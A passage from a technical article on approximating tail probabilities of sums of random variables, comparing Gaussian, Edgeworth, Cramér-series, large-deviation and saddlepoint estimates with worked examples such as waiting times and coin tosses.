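| 3 | n^(1/4) | 25 | 3,200 |
| 4 | n^(3/10) | 55 | 620 |
| 5 | n^(1/3) | 92 | 280 |
| 6 | n^(5/14) | 130 | 170 |
| 10 | n^(9/22) | 290 | 78 |

The distances in the third column are far beyond anything practical, since the Gaussian probability of exceeding 25 standard deviations is below 10⁻¹³⁰. In the last column, which matters more, including the skewness reduces the required number of contributions by a factor of 160. Including the fourth cumulant reduces it by another factor of five, and further cumulants bring only modest gains.

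If the contributions are symmetric, their odd cumulants are zero, and correcting for the fourth cumulant is enough to make the approximation work for x = o(n^(1/3)). For a fair coin, L(x) = −x⁴/(12n) − x⁶/(30n²) − …, so at x = 6 with 1,000 tosses the first term is −0.108 and the second is −0.0016.

All this assumes that the cumulants are known. If one can observe only the sum, they have to be estimated from samples. For a nearly Gaussian quantity, the sampling error of the j-th cumulant from N samples is about √(j!/N), which adds an error of about x^j/√(j!·N) to L(x). At x = 6, keeping the error in the fourth-cumulant term to 0.1 takes about 7 million samples, nine times as many as for the skewness term. The fifth cumulant takes 50 million and the sixth 300 million. The tenth takes about 10¹¹, as many as it takes to see a one-in-a-billion event 100 times. Estimating the first few cumulants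 therefore takes far fewer samples than counting rare events, but estimating the whole series does not. If one can sample the individual contributions, far fewer samples are needed, because dividing by powers of √n shrinks the sampling errors as well as the cumulants.

### Quantities that are not sums

The tilting argument uses the number of contributions only to keep the higher cumulants small. Döring and colleagues drop the sum altogether and assume this smallness directly, following work that Saulis and Statulevičius collected in a book in 1989. Let X be any quantity with mean zero and variance one, and suppose that for some number Δ and all j ≥ 3

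|κ_j(X)| ≤ (j−2)!/Δ^(j−2)

Then there are constants, the same for all such quantities, with which

P(X ≥ x) = exp(L(x)) · (1 − Φ(x)) · (1 + O((1 + x)/Δ)) for 0 ≤ x ≤ c·Δ

and |L(x)| is at most a constant times x³/Δ. The number Δ has taken the place of √n everywhere. The Gaussian has a small relative error when x is small compared with Δ^(1/3), and the approximation with cumulants up to order J when x is small compared with Δ^((J−1)/(J+1)).

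The condition also makes the power series of the cumulant generating function converge for |t| < Δ, so X is light-tailed and its distribution can be tilted by any such t.

For a sum, Δ is a fixed multiple of √n. A fair coin gives Δ = √n. Waiting times give √n/2, because their skewness of 2/√n already reaches the limit at j = 3. A gamma-distributed quantity generalises the sum of n waiting times to non-integer n, and its Δ has the same form even though there may be no terms to count. The bound could therefore also apply to the output of a neural network, if one could establish a value of Δ for it.

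When the terms of a sum depend on one another, Δ can differ from the square root of their number. Suppose a sum has N bounded terms, each dependent on at most D others. Döring and colleagues describe a bound by Féray, Méliot and Nikeghbali on the cumulants of such a sum. If the dependence is strong enough to make the variance of order N·(D + 1), the bound gives a Δ of order √(N/(D + 1)). A million terms that move together in groups of 100 then behave like 10,000 independent terms.

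Δ is determined by the worst cumulant, so it may be small for a quantity with almost no skewness and a large eighth cumulant, even though the Gaussian is excellent at moderate distances. The series also often works further out than the general theory guarantees. For waiting times, the guaranteed radius of convergence, 0.3Δ, is 0.15√n, while the series actually converges up to √n.

Sometimes an upper limit on a probability is enough. A similar cumulant condition, |κ_j(X)| ≤ j!/(2Δ^(j−2)), gives

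P(X ≥ x) ≤ exp(−x²/(2(1 + x/Δ)))

for every x ≥ 0, with no restriction on the range. Döring and colleagues prove this up to a constant factor, and credit Bentkus and Rudzkis with the version in which the factor is one. Waiting times satisfy this condition with Δ = √n. For 1,000 of them at x = 6 the limit is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, about 37 times the 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ that the Cramér series gives. The Gaussian estimate of 10⁻⁹ is closer but errs on the dangerous side.

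### When only some of the cumulants are under control

The results so far assume a bound on every cumulant, including those nobody has computed. Döring and colleagues also treat the case in which the bound |κ_j| ≤ (j−2)!/Δ^(j−2) holds only for j from 3 to s + 2, where s is an even number no larger than 2Δ². X may then be heavy-tailed, and its higher cumulants may not exist. The formula survives, with a series built from the cumulants up to order s and a relative error of order (1 + x)/√s, as long as

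x < √s/(3√e) ≈ 0.2·√s

Covering x = 3.09, where the Gaussian tail probability is one in a thousand, requires control of the cumulants up to order 236. Covering x = 6 requires control up to order 884.

In the table, five cumulants are enough at x = 6 for 280 waiting times because all the higher cumulants are known to be small and can be left out of the calculation. The situation here is different because the higher cumulants could be anything.

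Suppose a standard Gaussian variable is replaced, with probability 10⁻⁸, by a value just above 6. The probability of exceeding 6 rises by a factor of 11, but the mean and variance hardly change, and every even moment up to the tenth changes by less than 0.1%. The relative change is largest near the 36th moment, which increases by almost half. In general, an event at distance x has its greatest relative effect on moments of order about x², so a theorem that relies on only a fixed, small number of cumulants cannot exclude such an event.

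The same requirement arises in the proof. Ordinary tilting is impossible if X is heavy-tailed, so Döring and colleagues tilt with the degree-s Taylor polynomial of the exponential, plus a small term that makes the total weight equal to one. Some of the new weights can be negative, but the tilted measure is still close to a Gaussian. At the threshold, t·X is about x², and the polynomial approximates the exponential well there only if s is greater than about e·x², or 98 at x = 6. The theorem requires s to be nine times as large because of the proof technique.

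The formula is therefore guaranteed up to 0.2·√s, but it may also hold further out. For example, if someone has checked only the first 102 cumulants of an exact Gaussian, the theorem covers x up to about 2, although the formula is exact at every distance. Extending the guarantee requires more knowledge about the tail, such as a proof that the quantity is light-tailed with a known Δ.

The numerical constants are also an obstacle. With a million controlled cumulants, the theorem's explicit error bound at x = 6 is still about 109%, so it does not rule out a probability of zero. Döring and colleagues write that they know of no application of the explicit formula, and that what matters is that the bound stays finite as s grows. They use the theorem for a weaker cumulant bound that some heavy-tailed quantities satisfy, for which the reach is a smaller power of Δ.

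### The moderate deviation principle

The moderate deviation principle keeps the exponent −x²/2 and has only logarithmic accuracy. Its validity over the whole range also follows from the Cramér series. L(x) is at most a constant times x³/√n, so it is negligible compared with x²/2 whenever x is small compared with √n, even if L(x) itself is large.

The principle covers general sets as well as thresholds. For a sequence a that grows more slowly than √n, the logarithm of the probability that Z/a falls in a set B is about −a²·y²/2, where y is the point of B closest to zero. (Strictly, the theorem gives a lower bound using the interior of B and an upper bound using B with its boundary.) Under the cumulant bound for light tails, Döring and colleagues state the same result for quantities that are not sums, with Δ in place of √n. Fan and colleagues derive a "half-side" version for martingales, which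 holds only for sets of positive values because they assume exponential moments only on the positive side.

The principle gives the same exponent, −x²/2, for every light-tailed distribution, whether skewed or symmetric, and for both tails. For 1,000 waiting times at 6 standard deviations, exp(−x²/2) is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ on both sides, while the Cramér series gives 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ above the mean and 6.9 × 10⁻¹¹ below it. Above the mean, the simple exponential is only about twice too large because the missing skewness term happens to offset most of the missing factor 1/(x√(2π)). Below the mean, it is 220 times too large because both omissions inflate the estimate.

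Because the principle concerns limits, it gives no error at a particular n and x. The size of L(x) gives that error and can be estimated from the skewness. The principle is still useful for proofs and for comparing events whose exponents x²/2 differ by enough to outweigh any correction from L.

The Gaussian approximation to the logarithm of the tail probability stops working when x is proportional to √n. At that scale L(x) is no longer negligible compared with x²/2, and Cramér showed that the ratio of the true logarithm to the Gaussian one tends to a constant that generally differs from one.

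## What changes when the distance grows in step with √n?

When x grows in proportion to √n, the distance per contribution, a = x/√n, stays fixed. The probability then falls exponentially with n, at a rate that no fixed number of cumulants can determine.

### Cramér's large-deviation theorem

Let K₁(h) = ln E[exp(hX)] be the cumulant generating function of a single contribution X. The function K of the earlier sections belonged to the standardised sum, and the two are related by K(t) = n·K₁(t/√n). Cramér's theorem gives, for every a above zero,

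ln P(S ≥ n·a) / n → −I(a) as n → ∞

where the rate function I(a) is the largest value that h·a − K₁(h) takes over all h ≥ 0. The step from K₁ to I is the Legendre transform. To picture it, draw the curve K₁(h) and a straight line of slope a through the origin. I(a) is the widest vertical gap by which the line rises above the curve. At the widest gap the line and the curve have the same slope, so K₁′(h) = a, which makes h the tilt that turns a into the average contribution. For a Gaussian, K₁(h) = h²/2, the widest gap is at h = a, and I(a) = a²/2.

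One half of the theorem takes a single step and holds at every n. For any h ≥ 0, the quantity exp(h(S − n·a)) is at least one when the sum reaches the threshold and positive when it does not. Its average is therefore at least P(S ≥ n·a). That average is exp(−n(h·a − K₁(h))), and the best choice of h gives

P(S ≥ n·a) ≤ exp(−n·I(a)).

The other half, that the bound has the right exponent, follows from tilting. *A short proof of Cramér's theorem in R* (Cerf and Petit, 2010) proves it differently. If the first m contributions average at least a, and so do the next k, then all m + k do. The probability for m + k contributions is therefore at least the product of the probabilities for m and for k. It follows that ln P/n converges to its supremum over all n, which a convexity argument shows is −I(a). Cramér's own proof covered contributions that have a density. Herman Chernoff relaxed this condition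 in 1952, and Cerf and Petit's version has no condition on the distribution.

### How the rate function joins the Gaussian

Write σ_h for the standard deviation of one contribution after tilting by h, so that σ_h² = K₁″(h). *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) derives two useful facts about the Legendre transform: the slope of I at a is h, and its curvature there is 1/σ_h². At a = 0 there is no tilt, so the slope is zero and the curvature is one. I therefore starts out as a²/2, and the Cramér series L supplies the rest. Fan, Grama and Liu (2015), in *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables*, state the link as an identity, which in the notation used here is

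n·I(x/√n) = x²/2 − L(x).

The moderate and large regimes share one exponent. With a skewness of 1, the quadratic a²/2 differs from that exponent by about 1% at a = 0.03 and by about 10% at a = 0.3.

Cramér showed that, at fixed a, the ratio of the true log tail probability to the Gaussian one tends to 2I(a)/a². For three quarters heads in fair coin tosses this ratio is only 1.05, but the exponent grows with n, so an error of a few percent is still serious. With 10,000 tosses, the Gaussian tail probability is about 10²⁵ times too large.

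### Why a few cumulants cannot fix the probability

In the moderate regime, the higher terms of the Cramér series shrink as n grows, so a few terms are enough. But when x = a√n, the term in x^j is a constant times n·a^j, so every term is of order n. If the omitted terms add up to only 0.0001 per contribution, the estimate for a million contributions is wrong by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Adding more terms may not help, since the series can diverge. For waiting times it diverges when a > 1, although I(a) is finite at every distance.

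A finite number of cumulants does not determine I(a), because cumulants are the derivatives of K₁ at h = 0, while I(a) depends on K₁ at the tilt that moves the mean to a.

Cramér gave the clearest example at the start of his 1938 paper. If no contribution can exceed some value m, the sum cannot exceed n·m, so the probability that it lies more than m√n standard deviations out is zero. The Gaussian probability there is positive, and so is any estimate that multiplies it by an exponential. He concluded that one could hardly hope for formulas that are both simple and general unless x is small compared with √n.

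Three sorts of contribution show how much freedom the low cumulants leave:

- Gaussian contributions have mean zero and variance one.
- Three-valued contributions are 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each.
- Spiked contributions are Gaussian, except that with probability 10⁻⁸ the value 20 takes the place of the Gaussian one.

The three-valued contributions have the same first five cumulants as the Gaussian ones. The spiked contributions have a third cumulant of 0.00008 and a fourth of 0.0016. A Cramér series with four cumulants would put all three rate functions within 0.001 of a²/2 at every distance in the table.

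| Distance per contribution, a | I(a), Gaussian | I(a), three-valued | I(a), spiked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.447 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.211 | 0.823 |
| 1.8 | 1.620 | infinite | 1.058 |

At a = 0.5 the differences are too small to see, but at a = 1, with 100 contributions and x = 10, the tail probability of the spiked sum is about 100 times the Gaussian one.

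The disagreement also appears at less extreme probabilities when n is small. With 11 contributions and x = 6, a is 1.81. The Gaussian sum exceeds the threshold with probability 10⁻⁹, and the spiked sum with probability 6 × 10⁻⁸. The three-valued sum cannot exceed it, because its largest possible value is 5.74 standard deviations.

The spike matters because of the tilt, which at h = 0.8 multiplies the weight of the value 20 by exp(16), about 9 million, and so raises it from 10⁻⁸ to nearly 0.1. In the expansion of K₁ at that tilt, the spike's effect comes mainly from cumulants between roughly the tenth and the twentieth. Sampling single contributions would not easily reveal the spike either, since a million samples would have only a 1% chance of containing the value 20.

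No fixed number of cumulants is enough in general. A distribution on ten suitably chosen values can match the first 19 cumulants of a Gaussian, yet its sums have zero tail probability beyond a = 4.86. Getting I(a) right requires K₁ at the relevant tilt, either from a known formula for the distribution or from data that include the values that dominate after tilting.

### The Bahadur–Rao prefactor

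Even a perfectly known rate function gives only logarithmic accuracy. Bahadur and Rao (1960), in *On deviations of the sample mean*, supplied the missing factor:

P(S ≥ n·a) ≈ exp(−n·I(a)) / (h·σ_h·√(2πn))

Here h is again the solution of K₁′(h) = a, and σ_h the standard deviation of one contribution after tilting by h.

Both parts of the denominator come from undoing the tilt. The tilted sum has mean n·a and standard deviation σ_h·√n, so its density near the threshold is about 1/(σ_h·√(2πn)). An outcome at a distance y above the threshold gets the weight exp(−h·y), and these weights integrate to 1/h over positive y. For small a, h is close to a and σ_h is close to one, so the factor is close to 1/(x√(2π)), as in the Gaussian tail.

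The bare exponential is too large by a factor of about h·σ_h·√(2πn), which grows without limit as n increases. The refined formula's relative error tends to zero.

If the contributions take only evenly spaced values, with a spacing of d, the integral over y becomes a sum over the possible values. As Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády (2012), in *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities*, set out, one then has to replace 1/h by

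d / (1 − exp(−h·d))

provided that n·a is itself a possible value of the sum. For a fine grid this is close to 1/h again. If the threshold falls between two possible values, *Divergence Scaling for Distribution Matching* (2021) adds a factor exp(−h·d·θ), where θ is the fraction of a step from the threshold to the next value that counts. This fraction usually changes with n even if a stays fixed, so the prefactor multiplied by √n may never settle down. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes it as oscillating with n.

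The sum of 16 three-valued contributions shows the size of these effects. At x = 6 the threshold is 24, which lies between the adjacent possible values 13√3 ≈ 22.5 and 14√3 ≈ 24.2. The tilt is h = 1.89 and σ_h = 0.60. Counting the outcomes above the threshold by hand gives a total probability of 2001/6¹⁶.

| Method | Probability of exceeding x = 6 | Ratio to the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
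| Gaussian tail | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.39 |
| exp(−n·I(a)) alone | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.4 |
| Bahadur–Rao, ignoring the spacing | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.48 |
| Bahadur–Rao, with the spacing | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.02 |

The complete formula is accurate to within about 2% with only 16 contributions. The Gaussian has the wrong exponent, but it does better here than the bare exponential because it includes a prefactor and n is small. With 160 contributions at the same a, the Gaussian would be too large by a factor of more than 100,000, and the bare exponential typically by a factor of tens.

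Györfi and colleagues also rewrite the refined formula as a Gaussian tail with a slightly shifted threshold:

P(S ≥ n·a) ≈ 1 − Φ(√(2n·I(a − c/n)))

The shift c depends on a but not on n. Any other constant would leave the approximation off by a fixed factor, however large n is. For the number of heads in fair coin tosses, c lies between 0.5 and 0.534, close to the half step of the usual continuity correction.

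### What the two results require

Both results assume that the contributions are independent and have the same distribution. Cramér's theorem needs no other assumption, but it gives little information when the upper tail is heavy. In that case K₁(h) is infinite for every positive h, so only h = 0 remains in the Legendre transform and I(a) is zero for every a above zero. The theorem then establishes only that the probability falls more slowly than any exponential in n. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* gives the example of a power law with finite variance, whose sums obey the central limit theorem but have a rate function that is zero everywhere.

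The Bahadur–Rao formula needs a tilt h that solves K₁′(h) = a and lies inside the range where K₁ is finite. This requires a light upper tail, but the lower tail need not be light. It also means that a cannot be the largest possible value of a bounded contribution. For the three-valued contributions, when a = √3, all n of them must equal √3, which has probability exactly 6⁻ⁿ, with no factor of 1/√n.

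Some light-tailed distributions also have no suitable tilt beyond a certain distance. Suppose the density falls like exp(−y)/y⁴ for large y. K₁ is finite up to h = 1, and its slope is still finite there, so K₁′(h) = a has no solution once a exceeds that slope. Beyond that value of a, I(a) increases linearly. It still gives the right exponent, but the prefactor is different. Cramér's 1938 version of the refined formula therefore holds only for a below a limit that depends on the distribution.

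How fast the refined formula becomes accurate also depends on the distribution. The relative error is of order 1/n if the contributions have a density, or if they lie on a grid and n·a is a possible value of the sum. For cases in between, Györfi and colleagues quote an error of order 1/√n. Höglund (1979), in *A Unified Formulation of the Central Limit Theorem*, more cautiously states only that the error tends to zero in general. This convergence can be very slow for distributions that nearly lie on a grid.

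These are still statements about limits. For a given n, the 2015 paper by Fan and colleagues has an explicit bound when every contribution has variance one and is at most b in size. For x up to a fixed fraction of √n,

P(Z > x) = exp(−n·I(x/√n)) · (M(x) + r), with |r| ≤ 3.08·b/√n

where M(x) = exp(x²/2)·(1 − Φ(x)). For a million fair coin tosses and x = 6, M is 0.065 and r is at most 0.0031, so the estimate is guaranteed to within 5%. The price of this guarantee is that one has to know the rate function.

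The Bahadur–Rao formula itself is useless near the mean, where h tends to zero and 1/h blows up. Höglund avoids this by keeping the Gaussian form of the prefactor:

P(S ≥ n·a) ≈ exp(−n·I(a) + n·h²σ_h²/2) · (1 − Φ(h·σ_h·√n))

For contributions that do not lie on a grid, the relative error of this formula tends to zero uniformly from the mean out to any fixed distance that a tilt can reach, so the same formula covers central, moderate and large deviations. For contributions on a grid, Höglund replaces the Gaussian factor with one that accounts for the spacing.

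## How large are the errors on a sum whose exact tail is known?

For a sum of 100 exponential waiting times, the Gaussian tail probability is half the true one at 3 standard deviations, 21 times too small at 5, and 240 million times too small at 10. The tilted estimate, which uses the whole rate function, is within 3% of the true probability at all three distances. The errors of the other approximations fall in between, and most of these approximations fail at 10 standard deviations.

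### The exact tail

Suppose calls reach a switchboard at random, one per minute on average. The time until the 100th call is a sum of 100 independent waiting times, with mean 100 minutes and standard deviation 10. Totals of 130, 150 and 200 minutes are 3, 5 and 10 standard deviations above the mean.

The 100th call arrives after minute z exactly when at most 99 calls arrive in the first z minutes. The number of calls in that time has a Poisson distribution with mean z, so

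P(S > z) = exp(−z) · (1 + z + z²/2! + … + z⁹⁹/99!)

The same identity appears in *Special Values*, a page of reference formulas from NIST, the US standards institute. The last few terms make up most of the sum. At z = 200 the final term contributes 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the other 99 together contribute slightly less.

The approximations need only a few inputs. The standardised sum has skewness 0.2 and excess kurtosis 0.06, and its Cramér series is x³/(3Δ) − x⁴/(4Δ²) + …, where Δ here stands simply for √n = 10. Written as a function of x, the full large-deviation exponent is

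I(x) = Δx − Δ²·ln(1 + x/Δ)

and the tilted estimate is exp(x²/2 − I(x)) · (1 − Φ(x)). The Gaussian row agrees with Cook, in *Table of normal tail probabilities*, once one halves the entries there, which cover both tails.

| Estimate, n = 100 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.75 × 10⁻³ | 5.92 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Gaussian | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Edgeworth, one correction | 2.53 × 10⁻³ | 1.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.62 × 10⁻²² |
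| Edgeworth, two corrections | 2.78 × 10⁻³ | 3.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.30 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Cramér series, one term | 3.32 × 10⁻³ | 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.28 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Cramér series, two terms | 2.71 × 10⁻³ | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.17 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Tilted, full rate function | 2.82 × 10⁻³ | 6.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.86 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

### From 3 to 5 standard deviations

At x = 3 all the corrections help. Two Edgeworth corrections give the best estimate in the column, with an error below 1%, compared with 2.5% for the tilted estimate. An analyst who only needs probabilities of about one in 400 has no reason to use the tilted estimate.

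At x = 5, the Gaussian approximation gives a probability of one in 3.5 million, while the true probability is one in 169,000. With two Edgeworth corrections, the approximation gives 59% of the true probability. The Cramér series gives 3.1 times the true probability with one term and 65% of it with two. Cook advises questioning a model that assigns an extremely small probability to an event one has seen.

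Someone without the exact answer could use a rule from astrophysics to tell that the Edgeworth estimate at x = 5 is poor. Blinnikov and Moessner (1997), in *Expansions for nearly Gaussian distributions*, say that the error is about as large as the last term kept, so one should stop adding terms when that term becomes unacceptably large. They tested the expansion on chi-squared densities. A chi-squared variable with an even number of degrees of freedom is a rescaled sum of half as many waiting times. With 2 degrees of freedom (a single waiting time) the expansion soon diverged as they added terms, but with 20 it did much better.

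On the sum of 100 waiting times, the rule works at x = 5, where the second correction is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ and the remaining error is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. It fails at x = 10, where the second correction is 4.0 × 10⁻²¹ but the error is about 460,000 times larger. The ratio of the second correction to the first gives a better warning. It is about 0.2 at x = 3, 1.7 at x = 5 and 16 at x = 10. A rule based on the last term makes sense only while the terms are shrinking.

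### Why the Cramér series fails at 10 standard deviations

At x = 10, the Cramér series estimate is 1.2 million times too high with one term, 58,000 times too low with two, 8,300 times too high with three, and 2,100 times too low with four.

The terms in the exponent are 33.3, −25, 20, −16.7 and so on, and they add up to 19.3. The first few partial sums each miss this total by several units, which becomes a factor of thousands after exponentiation. The terms shrink slowly because x = √n is at the edge of the range where the series for waiting times converges. The series still converges at the edge, but the error after the x^J term is about 50/J, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 500 cumulants. The rate function gives the total directly as 50 − 100·(1 − ln 2).

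At this distance the Gaussian has the wrong shape as well as the wrong value. The review *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* points out that the rate function for waiting times is a parabola only near the mean and becomes a straight line far above it, so large upward fluctuations are exponentially distributed. At x = 10 the slope of I(x) is 5, while the Gaussian exponent has slope 10. Moving out one more standard deviation therefore reduces the tail probability by a factor of roughly e⁵, while the Gaussian approximation reduces it by more than e¹⁰.

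### What error remains after tilting

The tilted estimate is 2.5% too high at x = 3, 1.8% at x = 5 and 1.0% at x = 10, so its relative error falls as x increases. Döring and colleagues derive the corresponding estimate for the probability density of this sum, and its relative error does not depend on x. That error comes entirely from Stirling's approximation to a factorial, which makes the density about 0.08% too high for n = 100.

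The rest of the error in the tail probability comes from treating the tilted sum as Gaussian. Tilting a waiting time gives another waiting time, so the tilted sum still has skewness 0.2, which causes a relative error of about 0.1/x at large x. One Edgeworth correction applied to the tilted sum removes most of this error, leaving 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.07% at the three distances. The same kind of correction was useless at x = 10 before tilting, but it works very well afterwards because the threshold now lies at the centre of the distribution.

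Statisticians call this combination the saddlepoint approximation. *Saddlepoint approximation for Student's t-statistic with no moment conditions* compares it to the Edgeworth expansion, because large-deviation theory supplies the leading term of the saddlepoint approximation just as the Gaussian supplies that of the Edgeworth expansion. In that paper's test on the t-statistic (a sample mean divided by its estimated standard error) of exponential samples, the Edgeworth expansion was more accurate than the Gaussian over the whole range, and the saddlepoint error never exceeded 20%. *Multivariate saddlepoint approximations in tail probability and conditional inference* (2010) contains a similar test on two sums, each of two waiting times, with one waiting time in common. There too, the Gaussian became less accurate in the far tail, while the saddlepoint errors stayed stable. Neither test concerns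 a plain sum, but both show the pattern in the table.

### A hundred times as many contributions

With 10,000 waiting times, a total of 10,500 is 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the exact probability of a total at least that large is 4.28 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives each estimate divided by the exact value.

| Estimate at x = 5, divided by the exact value | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
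| Gaussian | 0.048 | 0.67 |
| Edgeworth, one correction | 0.25 | 0.949 |
| Edgeworth, two corrections | 0.59 | 0.996 |
| Cramér series, one term | 3.1 | 1.017 |
| Cramér series, two terms | 0.65 | 1.001 |
| Tilted, full rate function | 1.018 | 1.002 |

The Gaussian approximation is now too low by a factor of only 1.5, and any correction reduces the error to a few percent or less. The two-term Cramér series is slightly more accurate than the full rate function, but only because the terms it leaves out happen to offset the skewness of the tilted sum.

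The improvement depends on x staying at 5. If the total is instead 15,000, the waiting times again average half a standard deviation above their mean, as they did with 100 waiting times and a total of 150. Then x = 50, and the Gaussian approximation is too low by a factor of about 10¹³².

Elezović reports the same effect for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. The quantity being approximated is the average shortfall in heads below a fifth of the tosses, counted as zero when there is no shortfall. The Gaussian overstates this average by a factor of 6.3 with 200 tosses, 32 with 400 and 853 with 800. The tilted formula's error roughly halves each time the number of tosses doubles, from 8.4% to 4.3% to 2.2%.

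### One hundred heads

The number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, so 100 heads is 10 standard deviations above the mean. The waiting-time example also had 100 terms and an event 10 standard deviations out. The probability of 100 heads is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, and the Gaussian estimate of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ is about ten million times too high.

Majumdar and Schehr (2017) introduce the subject in *Large Deviations* with the event that all N coins land heads. Its exact probability is exp(−N·ln 2), while the Gaussian exponent gives roughly exp(−N/2). The rate function equals ln 2 for this event, so the large-deviation exponential is exact, with no prefactor. The same is true of any sum of bounded contributions at its largest possible value.

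The Gaussian exponent is 50 for both sums, but the true exponent is 69.3 for the 100 coins and 30.7 for the waiting times. By coincidence, these are exactly the same distance from 50. A hundred heads is as rare as a Gaussian event at 11.5 standard deviations, and a total of 200 minutes is as rare as one at 7.9.

The corrections don't rescue the Gaussian for the coins either:

- The skewness is zero, so the first Edgeworth correction vanishes, and the second makes the probability negative, at −5.5 × 10⁻²³.
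- The Cramér series is 2,300 times too high after its first nonzero term and 83 times too high after its second. All its terms have the same sign, so the estimate falls with each one. It drops below the truth at the seventh nonzero term and ends 25 times too low, because the Gaussian tail brings in a prefactor of about 1/25 that the true probability lacks.
- The usual continuity correction, which moves the threshold to 99.5 heads, makes the overestimate worse, at 26 million times.

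Closer to the mean, the Gaussian can look much more accurate than it is. The chance of at least 75 heads, 5 standard deviations out, is 2.82 × 10⁻⁷, and the Gaussian gives 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The two agree to within 2% because two errors nearly cancel. The number of heads has thinner tails than a Gaussian, which makes the estimate too high, but a threshold at exactly 75 leaves out half of the probability of that outcome, which makes it too low. With the continuity correction, the estimate is 1.7 times too high. The close agreement at 75 heads therefore gives no warning of the error at 100 heads.

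The total waiting time also behaves differently below its mean. The probability that it is at most 50 minutes, 5 standard deviations below the mean, is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the Gaussian overstates by a factor of about 900. A total 10 standard deviations below the mean would be zero, which is impossible.

| Event 10 standard deviations out, 100 contributions | True probability | Gaussian estimate of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ is |
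|---|---|---|
| Waiting times add up to 200 minutes or more | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 240 million times too low |
| Gaussian contributions, either side | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | exact |
| All coins land heads | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 10 million times too high |
| Waiting times add up to zero | 0 | too high by any factor |

After standardising, all four rows have the same mean, variance, x and n, so these numbers cannot determine the direction or size of the Gaussian approximation's error. The skewness would give the right direction for the waiting times in both tails, but it is zero for the coins, where the direction depends on the fourth and higher cumulants.

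## When does a single extreme contribution decide the tail?

A sum can land far above its mean because all of its contributions are slightly high or because one of them is enormous. The first case is more likely when the contributions are light-tailed, and the tilted estimates describe it. When the contributions are heavy-tailed, the second becomes more likely beyond some distance from the mean, where the Gaussian approximation can underestimate the tail probability by an arbitrarily large factor.

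### Comparing the two routes

The sum of n standardised contributions is more than x standard deviations above its mean when it exceeds x√n. With 10,000 contributions and x = 6, this threshold is 600. The contributions can reach it together by averaging 0.06 each, or one contribution can exceed 600 while the others have a sum of typical size. The first route has roughly the Gaussian probability, exp(−x²/2) up to a prefactor. The second has probability of about n·P(X > x√n), where X is a single contribution, because any of the n contributions can be the large one. The single large contribution becomes the more likely route near the x at which the two probabilities are equal.

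Suppose first that a single contribution has the light tail exp(−t·y). The probability that one contribution produces the whole deviation x√n then has exponent t·x√n, which equals x²/2, the exponent for a small shift shared by all contributions, only at x = 2t√n. Since x is much smaller than √n in the moderate regime, the shared shift is always more likely there.

Now let the tail be exp(−y^α) with α between 0 and 1. Probabilists call such tails stretched exponential or Weibull-like. They fall faster than any power law but still count as heavy-tailed. Setting x²/2 equal to (x√n)^α gives

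x = 2^(1/(2−α)) · n^(α/(2(2−α)))

The crossover grows like n^0.3 for α = 3/4, n^(1/6) for α = 1/2 and n^(1/14) for α = 1/4. The factor n in front of the single-contribution probability does not change these powers. For a million contributions, ignoring constants, the crossover is at about 63, 10 and 2.7 standard deviations respectively.

A. V. Nagaev worked out exact tail formulas for such sums in the 1960s. *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables* (Brosset, Klein and colleagues, 2020) approximates only the logarithm of the tail probability, which gives a simpler picture. When the threshold is well below n^(α/(2(2−α))), this logarithm is the Gaussian one. When it is well above, the logarithm is that of the probability that the largest contribution alone exceeds the threshold. At the crossover scale, one contribution covers part of the distance to the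 threshold and the others together cover the rest, and the most likely split determines the logarithm.

When α = 1/2 and the tail exponent is √y, combining small shifts with one large contribution lowers the crossover from 1.59·n^(1/6) to 1.5·n^(1/6). Sums that exceed a threshold just below this point typically do so through small shifts alone, while just above it one contribution typically supplies two thirds of the distance to the threshold.

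### An almost Gaussian variable with a heavy tail

Döring and colleagues have an example that needs no sum at all. Let G be a standard Gaussian and Y an independent positive variable with P(Y ≥ y) = exp(−y^α). For a small number ε, set

X = G + ε·Y

There are two simple ways for X to exceed x. G can exceed x alone, with probability close to exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). Or ε·Y can exceed x while G is merely positive, with probability ½·exp(−(x/ε)^α). Both are lower bounds on the true tail, and the second overtakes the first at about

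x = (2^(1/α)/ε)^(α/(2−α))

For α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this is 7.4 standard deviations. The variable looks Gaussian by ordinary measures, with mean 0.02, standard deviation 1.001, skewness 0.0006 and excess kurtosis 0.0003. At x = 10, a Cramér series with these cumulants raises the Gaussian tail by less than 30%, but the second lower bound alone is more than a billion times the Gaussian tail.

The parameter ε corresponds to 1/√n, because standardising a sum divides each contribution by √n. Replacing ε by 1/√n turns ε^(−α/(2−α)) into n^(α/(2(2−α))), the crossover found above. The lower bound exceeds the Gaussian approximation past this scale, so no better proof could extend the approximation further.

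### Cumulants that grow too fast

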